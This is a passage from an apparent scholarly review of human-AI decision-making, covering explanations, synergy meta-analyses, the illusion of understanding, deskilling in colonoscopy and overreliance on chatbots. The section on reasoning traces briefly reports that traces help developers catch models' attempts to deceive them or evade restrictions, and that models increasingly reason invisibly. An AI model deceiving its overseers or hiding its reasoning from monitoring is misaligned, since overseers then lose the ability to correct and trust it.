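| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The factory workers who saw heatmaps followed more of the AI's right outputs and overruled more of its wrong ones than workers without heatmaps, as advocates of explanations had hoped. They took no longer, and on average they did slightly better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent.

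Radiologists with heatmaps were also more accurate, but they overruled fewer of the AI's errors. They agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy improved because it was usually right. Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefits mainly to people more often following correct outputs and overruling wrong ones, but only the factory workers did both.

Radiologists with and without heatmaps both found 90.4 per cent of the lesions, and the improvement with heatmaps came entirely from fewer false alarms. The AI alone found only 71.4 per cent, so the radiologists still contributed a good deal. But the AI judged more images correctly overall. The published percentages work out to about 45 of the 50 images for the AI, 40 for radiologists with heatmaps and 36 for those without. Whether the radiologists or the AI did better depends on how much worse it is to miss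 a lesion than to send a healthy patient for another scan.

Fok and Weld's condition may explain why the two groups differed. A factory worker had a picture of a faultless board beside the one being inspected, so she could compare the coloured spot on both boards and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist looking at a coloured spot still has to judge whether the shadow there is a lesion. If the AI has missed a lesion, its heatmap may not highlight it, so she would have to search the whole image anyway.

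This reading is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in many other ways. The figures for how often people overruled the AI's errors are less reliable than those for accuracy, because the AI made so few errors. Its published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five images in each experiment, so one unusually obvious fault or unusually misleading heatmap could have shifted the percentages considerably.

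### Pooling the experiments

To find out what happens more generally, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy or the size of errors, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

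g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better party alone) / typical spread of scores

The effect size g is the difference between two scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If the AI alone is right 80 per cent of the time, people working with it are right 78 per cent of the time, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then g is (78 − 80) / 10, or −0.2, before that correction. A positive g means synergy.

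The average effect across all the experiments was g = −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), meaning that people and AI together did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. They did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), so the AI usually helped. But when the AI was better than the people, their involvement usually made its results worse.

It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination had a g of 0.46, and when the AI outperformed people, it was −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

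| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has mistaken one species for another. But when a person can barely tell a fake review from a real one, she has little basis for deciding whether she or the AI is right.

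Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to pay less attention to both. For explanations, this goes too far. The pooled comparison combines explanations as different as a path through a maze and a list of factors in a credit score, so benefits from one kind could be hidden by failures of the other. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. The analysis does count against the idea that adding an explanation of any kind will generally help. It provides little evidence about explanations written by today's language models, because most of the experiments predate them.

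### Learning what an explanation is worth

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same experiments in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers reporting them included outcome feedback, in which participants learn the right answer as they go along. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session without finding out when the AI had been wrong.

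The effect size (g) was −0.31 (95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11) when people received explanations but no feedback, and 0.3 (−0.18 to 0.48) when they received both. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

A person could learn from feedback which explanations to distrust. Suppose a factory worker finds that whenever the heatmap colours the edge of a board, the supposed fault turns out to be dust. She can then use the heatmap to catch that error, although she couldn't have recognised it from the heatmap alone. Without feedback, she might see hundreds of such heatmaps and never learn this. Feedback should matter less when people can check an explanation directly. In the maze study, participants had feedback during practice but none in the main test, and the path still helped them in the largest mazes.

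Berger and colleagues call their results "by no means definitive". The figure of 0.3 is based on 24 results from only five papers, and its interval includes zero, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. No experiment in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways that favoured synergy. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

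In Bansal and colleagues' study, one of the five papers, participants who had explanations and feedback did better together with the AI than either did alone. The pooled analysis counts this as synergy with explanations and feedback. But participants who had feedback and saw only the AI's confidence did just as well. A positive g means that the combination beat both the people and the AI working alone, but the explanation may not be the reason.

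To separate the effects of explanations from those of feedback, researchers would have to randomly assign people to four groups that receive explanations, feedback, both, or neither. They would then have to count how many correct outputs each group followed and how many wrong ones it rejected, using cases where the AI is not far better than the people.

Even if feedback proves to be what makes explanations useful, people in many jobs get little of it. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn less from feedback that is late or unreliable. By the time the sales planner finds out how the chairs sold, she may have forgotten the explanation. A bank gets no feedback on the applicants it refuses.

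## Does an explanation give understanding, or only the feeling of it?

People who never find out which of a system's outputs were wrong may judge an explanation by whether it made them feel that they understood. Designers often do much the same when they ask users how clear an explanation was. This feeling is a poor guide to understanding, because people also have it about things they turn out to be unable to explain.

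### Zips and can openers

Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, connecting each step to the next.
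4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

The later ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who tries to name the capital of Peru soon discovers whether she can, but someone thinking about a zip can picture the slider and the teeth, and may mistake that for knowing how they hold a coat together.

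A fall in people's ratings of their own understanding does not prove that they found a particular gap in their knowledge. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people who had to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, also gave lower ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Failing at one explanation may make people more modest in general. Researchers have to test people to find out what they understand.

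Shallow understanding is often good enough. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, points out that people have rough frameworks of expectations and can rely on what others know. A person can do up a coat without knowing how a zip works. The illusion of understanding matters more when a person has to predict where a system will go wrong.

### Explanations of a loan model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure to a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants played private lenders on an invented website and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with the model's estimate of the risk of default. The explanations coloured a borrower's details red if they raised the estimate above the average of 32 per cent, and blue if they lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 points.

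In the online version, 107 people first studied the predictions alone, then explored the explanations. They wrote down how they thought the model worked, took an eight-question test, mostly about what risk the model would give a new applicant, and finally saw their results. They rated their understanding at each stage.

| After this stage | Average rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Studying the predictions alone | 4.33 |
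| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.64 |

The explanations made people feel that they understood more, and that feeling clearly weakened only after they saw their test results. On average, they had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, when guessing would have given 1.86. Their final rating of their understanding was lower than their first, so they had overrated it even before they saw an explanation. They did better than chance, which suggests they had learned something, but nobody took the test without explanations, so the study can't show how much they learned from the colours.

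Chromik and colleagues also ran the study with 40 people supervised by a moderator. These participants spent longer writing, and their ratings fell at that stage, from 4.60 to 3.95. Trying to explain a model may therefore correct people's confidence only if they make a serious attempt.

Participants could read each explanation correctly and still fail to predict the next estimate, because attributions hide how factors combine. Suppose a model gives a risk of 30 per cent to a salaried applicant with a clean credit record. A bad record alone raises this to 40, self-employment alone leaves it at 30, and both together raise it to 60. For an applicant with both, the explanation has to divide 30 extra points between two factors. Chromik and colleagues' method, which uses Shapley values from game theory, averages each factor's effect over every order in which one could add the factors:

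- bad record: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points
- self-employment: (0 + 20) / 2 = 10 points

A lender who sees "self-employed: +10" will expect a self-employed applicant with a clean record to get 40 per cent, but the model gives that applicant 30. (Real tools measure from the average prediction rather than from one type of applicant, but the difficulty is the same.)

The display does not show the lender that the 10 points depend on the bad record. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) cites evidence that people are especially likely to misread an explanation when they struggle to see what it leaves out, and proposes explanations that complement one another. A second explanation, that a clean record would have brought the same applicant down to 30, might help this lender.

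Later work suggests that chatbots can strengthen the illusion. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students had to explain the answers to four questions. One group first asked a version of ChatGPT that gave prepared answers, another read the same answers as plain text, and a third got no help. The chatbot group's ratings of their own explanations fell furthest below what they had expected. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of the reading group. Since both groups got the same text, the difference probably came from getting it through a chat. However, the groups were small, and the students were learning about the world rather than about an AI's decision.

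Researchers who measure only perceived understanding cannot detect an illusion of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which had 128 participants, explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of how well they understood charts about an AI's output and how much they trusted it. These ratings cannot show whether people understood the charts better or only felt that they did.

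### A plausible story about the wrong cause

Suppose the sales planner's software explains its forecast of 1,400 chairs by saying "demand for garden furniture is rising". The explanation sounds right to her because she has heard the same from suppliers. But the forecast is high because of last April's promotion, and it would hardly change if the upward trend were removed from the data.

The explanation is plausible but not faithful, because it does not describe what produced the forecast. It is also worse than no explanation, because it gives the planner a reason to accept 1,400 without looking further, when she might otherwise have wondered about the promotion.

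*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which reflect how the system reached its output. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are dangerous because they give people a false picture of the system and lead them to trust it without good reason. A faithful but implausible explanation can be useful. If a forecast depended on one shop's sales on one Saturday, a faithful explanation would look odd, and that would be a good reason to doubt the forecast. A designer who rewrites explanations until users find them convincing may remove such warnings.

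Explanations can also be wrong about the case itself. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Explanations that did not match the picture made participants, especially non-experts, less accurate. An expert can presumably see that a bird lacks the markings mentioned in the explanation. But in other work that the paper reviews, more correct explanations were associated with worse understanding on some data sets, possibly because they were more complex.

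### Does written reasoning report what produced the answer?

Many language models write a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's accounts of its output are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced it. This argument is stronger when a user asks for the explanation afterwards, since the model then writes new text to fit an existing answer. It is weaker for a reasoning trace, because the model generates its answer partly from the trace.

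Researchers can test a model's reasoning trace by adding something to a question that may change the answer, such as a note on a chemistry question suggesting that the answer is C. If the model switches to C but its trace contains only chemistry, the trace has left out the note that changed the answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several studies which found that models' reasoning is not always faithful, and others which found only a loose link between a correct reasoning trace and a correct answer. In an article on OpenAI's study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the Russian business site Инк notes that reading traces still helps developers catch attempts to deceive them or get round restrictions, though the traces may be incomplete. This evidence supports treating a trace as a clue to how a model reached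 its answer, but not as a record of it.

Ordinary users often don't see the trace anyway. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Five ways to present an answer

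Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who cannot check an answer for themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

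- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with an argument for it, which another model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments both for and against it, also by another model

The paper reports the share of right answers that people accepted and their overall accuracy. Half of R1's answers were right, so the share of wrong answers that people rejected is twice the overall accuracy minus the share of right answers they accepted. When people saw only the answer, they rejected 46.7 per cent of the wrong ones (2 × 53.8 − 60.9).

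| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, mostly within a point of these.)

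Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support such a sharp contrast, because traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, and people who saw them were as accurate overall as people who saw both sides. They also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their data, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for traces and 41 per cent for two-sided explanations.

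The study is also too small to show which explanation best helps people catch errors. Each condition includes only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. People rejected about 53 of these after reading both sides, 45 after reading a trace and 47 after seeing the answer alone. Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error for comparing two conditions would be about 14 points, so chance could easily produce these differences.

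If the differences are real, which explanation is better depends on how often the system is wrong. Traces and two-sided explanations tied on accuracy because R1 was wrong half the time. Suppose people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates, but the assistant was right 90 per cent of the time. They would then be correct in 73 per cent of cases with traces and 66 per cent with two-sided explanations, though accepting every answer would beat both. With an assistant that was right only 20 per cent of the time, they would be correct in 51 per cent of cases with traces and 56 per cent with two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations would therefore suit an unreliable system, or a decision in which accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

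Participants who saw an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments, 72 per cent of the two-sided explanations and 57 per cent of the traces. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments, which most often gave people this sense of understanding. That model had received only the problem and R1's answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, so its arguments could have described R1's reasoning only by coincidence.

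Participants judged the answer correctly 67 per cent of the time when they found the trace unhelpful, and 56 per cent of the time when they found it helpful. They may have taken a muddled trace as a warning that the answer might be wrong.

Two-sided explanations are meant to supply warnings, but these can be vague. In the paper's example, R1 solves an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer lists mistakes someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong. A person who can do the integral then knows what to check, but someone who can't has no way to tell whether R1 made any of those mistakes.

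### Finding a planted mistake

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used easier problems. Fifty people examined GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic word problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. The solutions typically took about four steps, and some contained a single error that the researchers had planted. Each participant saw solutions in six formats.

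| Format | Chosen as favourite | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps in order | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

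The most popular format, which put the plan first, was one of the worst for locating errors. A plan may make a solution look orderly without making any step easier to check. People most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors. They did locate most of the errors in it, but they also saw more errors that weren't there than in any other format.

The differences in false alarms rest on very few cases. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so 7.7 and 19.2 per cent probably represent two and five false alarms. The difference in locating errors between plain steps and plan-first solutions is larger, but the formats also varied in length and wording, which may explain some of it.

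Plain steps seem to have helped these people more than traces helped Palod and colleagues' participants, likely in part because they could check the steps. Anyone who reads that three boxes of 12 eggs contain 38 eggs can redo the arithmetic, whether or not the model reached its answer that way. Few people can do the same with an integral from an engineering exam. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since finding a planted error in a text is easier than judging an answer whose reasoning may have left out something important.

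### Something to check

A person can check an explanation if it makes a specific claim that she can compare with outside evidence. "Demand for garden furniture is rising" is too vague for the planner to test before noon. If the explanation is "Last April's promotion added 350 chairs to the forecast", she can check the sales records for the promotion, and someone can rerun the model without it to see whether the forecast drops to 1,050.

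The planner learns about the world from the first check and about the model from the second. People in the maze study only had to check the path, but the planner wants to correct the forecast by removing what the model added. If the explanation is unfaithful, she could remove chairs that the model never counted. People who use an explanation to correct a system, or to predict what it will do next, therefore need it to be faithful. Somebody has to test this by changing the inputs and seeing what happens, because reading the explanation more carefully won't show whether it is faithful.

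The planner could test her understanding in a similar way. Before showing its forecast for garden benches, the software could prompt her to predict the figure from what she has learned about the chairs. If she is far off, she finds out within a minute that she understands the model less well than she thought, rather than when the sales figures arrive in May.

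## Does long reliance weaken the judgement needed to object, and what preserves it?

A planner learns to spot a bad forecast partly by making her own forecasts. If software makes them all for ten years, she may lose that ability, and whoever replaces her may never acquire it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft long before offices and hospitals used machine learning.

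### Less practice, harder cases

Bainbridge's argument has five steps:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave people the rest.
2. Operators then mostly watch the system and take over when it fails.
3. They no longer practise controlling the plant, so their skills and knowledge fade.
4. When they have to take over, something unusual has probably happened, and handling it takes more skill than normal.
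5. Operators therefore face the hardest cases with the least practice.

Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot in both directions. Bainbridge points out that an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. Such operators also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own mistake, so they lose some of their ability to monitor themselves along with their skill.

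Monitoring is also hard to sustain, because even highly motivated people cannot stay alert to a rare signal for more than about half an hour. Some plants require operators to keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can copy figures into it without taking them in.

Companies often install an automatic system because it makes better decisions than people do. Operators then cannot check each decision as the system makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge argues that if operators are to check the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when other methods would be more efficient. This is an early argument for using interpretable models even though they may perform less well.

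A more reliable system makes the problem worse because it gives operators less practice. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations would lack those skills.

The argument relies mostly on general findings about memory and attention, and it fits some jobs better than others. A plant operator may not touch the controls for weeks. The sales planner still sees every forecast and changes some of them, though this exercises only part of the skill needed to make a forecast.

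*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three ways AI can harm people's skills. Deskilling means losing a skill, never-skilling means failing to develop it because the AI does the work that would have taught it, and mis-skilling means learning the AI's errors. The people who kept repeating a biased system's mistakes on medical images after it was removed are an example of mis-skilling.

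### Colonoscopies without AI

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI ran only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on days without it in the three months after.

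Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done afterwards on days without it. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The AI may not have caused the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, so the patients may also have differed. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but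 they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

Detection on days with the AI was 25.3 per cent, lower than before the centres began using the AI, though the difference could be due to chance. If it was not, either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or something else lowered detection on all days. The largest falls also occurred at the two centres with the highest starting rates, where some decline was likely anyway if those rates had been high partly by luck.

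If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill. Three months is a short time to lose skills built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, as though they were waiting for it to point things out. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to this and other letters, described their study as hypothesis-generating.

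A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using AI altogether (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

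| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after AI use ended than before it began. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

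The trial does not rule out some deskilling, however. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the final phase.

Two other studies found no deskilling either. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors. In colonoscopies without AI, those who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors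 who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. However, it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

Even so, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses in a US survey feared losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The Norwegian trial, which is not among the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised, gives some reason to think they may not last. But no study has followed doctors over the decades it takes one generation to replace another.

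These studies also measure how well doctors find growths on their own, which is only part of being able to object to a system. A doctor who searches less carefully will probably also miss more of the growths that the AI fails to mark, but none of the studies counted these misses.

### Keeping in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. If a hospital records only doctors' performance with AI, it may not notice that their unaided skill is fading.

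The Polish results are a reason to doubt that such sessions are enough. The AI was off for almost half of the colonoscopies after its introduction, and detection fell most in those procedures. Switching it off can also harm patients. Less experienced doctors in Norway found a polyp in about eight more patients per hundred with the AI than before they had it. A simulator would avoid that harm, but Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

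Practice is much easier for the sales planner. She could forecast ten products a month before looking at the software's figures, then later compare both forecasts with actual sales. This would exercise her skill and show her which products she tends to forecast better than the model.

### Learning from results

The planner would then learn from outcome feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters when people consult a chatbot.

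In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. About half of them then discussed five of the questions with a language model. On the first four, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Only some students learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth question was always one that the student had answered correctly, with average confidence of 95 per cent, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it talked into that answer.

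| Model's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to resist a model that had always been wrong, but two thirds of those who had learned to trust a good model gave up a correct answer the first time it misled them. Every switch in the table was a mistake. Feedback taught students how reliable the model had been but did not help them notice when it was wrong.

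Students without feedback had some sense of when the model was wrong. When it disagreed with them on the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students also rated a model that was always wrong as less accurate than one that was always right, yet on the last question they followed the two about equally often (89 and 90 per cent). In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks like monitoring without control, because the students noticed a difference but did not act on it.

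Jones and colleagues found that trust started high and fell only when feedback exposed errors, so someone who never learns the results may keep trusting a poor assistant. They had expected trust to start low and grow as the model proved reliable. Their experiments were severe tests, with only five conversations each and a model told to argue as persuasively as possible. The pooled experiments on explanations also suggest that feedback matters, though less conclusively.

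### Judging an adviser without the answers

People can sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without ever learning the right answers. Jones and colleagues describe a study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This can work because a good adviser agrees more often with someone who is usually right. If a person is right with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *a*, their errors are independent and each question has two possible answers, then:

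chance of agreement = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

| How often the person is right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

Whether an adviser agrees with people is most informative about its accuracy on questions that people nearly always get right. Their confident answers are therefore a good test of an adviser, if their confidence tracks their accuracy. When people are usually wrong, the worse adviser agrees with them more often. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had got exactly half of them right. Agreement therefore gave students no information about the adviser's accuracy, which may explain why they learned so little without feedback.

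Agreement is also misleading when two sources share the same errors, as hurricane models can when they start from the same data. A chatbot that agrees with people to please them will likewise earn trust it doesn't deserve.

Numerical advice can give people further clues. Jones and colleagues cite a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people estimated the dates of historical events. Even someone who doesn't know the exact year of the US constitution can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is unreliable. The planner could likewise dismiss a forecast of 14,000 chairs, but she has no such clue that a forecast of 1,400 is too high.

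### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three: making people decide before they saw the advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only on request. These reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were also greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

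Less overreliance does not guarantee better decisions. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 80 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI, which was correct on 92.5 per cent of the pairs, gave its advice immediately for half of them and only on request for the other half. People requested it about a quarter of the time.

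Overall accuracy was much the same either way. With advice on request, people did slightly worse on pairs the AI had judged correctly and somewhat better on pairs it had got wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance. When an AI is wrong about only 12 pairs in 160, people have few errors to avoid and many chances to miss good advice. People followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure.

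Deciding first gives people an answer of their own to compare with the system's. This may have helped the participants in the New York flats experiment who wrote down an estimate before using the model. But the dermatologists also decided first, and they kept their own answers when they would have done better to copy the system's. The students in the chatbot experiments had also answered every question beforehand, and many were still persuaded by the model's responses to give up correct answers. Deciding first therefore shows people where they disagree with a system, but they still have to work out which answer is right.

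In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), 342 students first answered reasoning questions alone. Two thirds of them then consulted ChatGPT, and half of those saw a short reflection prompt before giving their final answer. Students without the prompt accepted 62.4 per cent of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 39.7 per cent for students with it. The students who saw the prompt also judged more accurately how much ChatGPT had influenced them.

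Such a prompt raises accuracy only if the extra advice it leads people to reject is more often wrong than right. Suppose ChatGPT gives 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones. At these rates, the prompt would stop a student accepting four or five of the wrong ones. If it also made her reject five more of the right ones, her accuracy would not improve. Ren concludes that the prompt helped students tell useful from misleading advice without making them reject AI altogether. But the study covers a single session, and people who see the same prompt every day may come to answer it without thinking, as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs.

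### Evidence in place of a recommendation

A system can also leave out the recommendation. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against the options they are considering. For the chairs, such a system might show that garden furniture has sold well since January, which supports 1,400, and that last April's figures include a promotion, which counts against that number. The planner would have to weigh the evidence herself.

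In a 2024 study, Le, Miller and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions with this kind of support than with a recommendation. They went along with fewer of the model's errors but also missed slightly more of its correct answers. Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments were a weaker version of the idea, because people saw them alongside an answer the AI had already given. Both approaches take more effort than reading a recommendation, and they help only people who know enough to weigh the evidence.

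### The right to adjust

Letting people change a system's output can also raise accuracy by encouraging them to use the system. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiments, people used a model more readily when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Their forecasts became more accurate, mainly because more of them used a model that forecast better than they did, so the result doesn't show that they could tell which forecasts needed changing.

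A tight limit on adjustments could even do harm in the planner's job. If she may change a forecast by at most 10 per cent, she can cut 1,400 chairs only to 1,260, although she knows that without the promotion the figure should be about 1,050. At the four companies Fildes and colleagues studied, the large adjustments were the ones that tended to help, and such a limit would block them. She would do better with a form that sets no limit but has her record any information the model lacks and how many chairs she is adding or subtracting because of it.

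## What does meaningful human control require, in ethics and in law?

A person can have the right to change a system's output and still have almost no influence on it. Suppose the baker's loan application reaches a clerk at the bank. A credit agency's software has given her a score of 41, and the bank normally refuses anyone below 50. The clerk has four minutes per application and cannot see what lowered the score. He may approve her only if he writes a justification to his manager. He signs the refusal, which satisfies any rule that a human must make the final decision, although the result would have been the same without him.

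Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons popularised the term "meaningful human control". They agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but did not agree on what it consisted of. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

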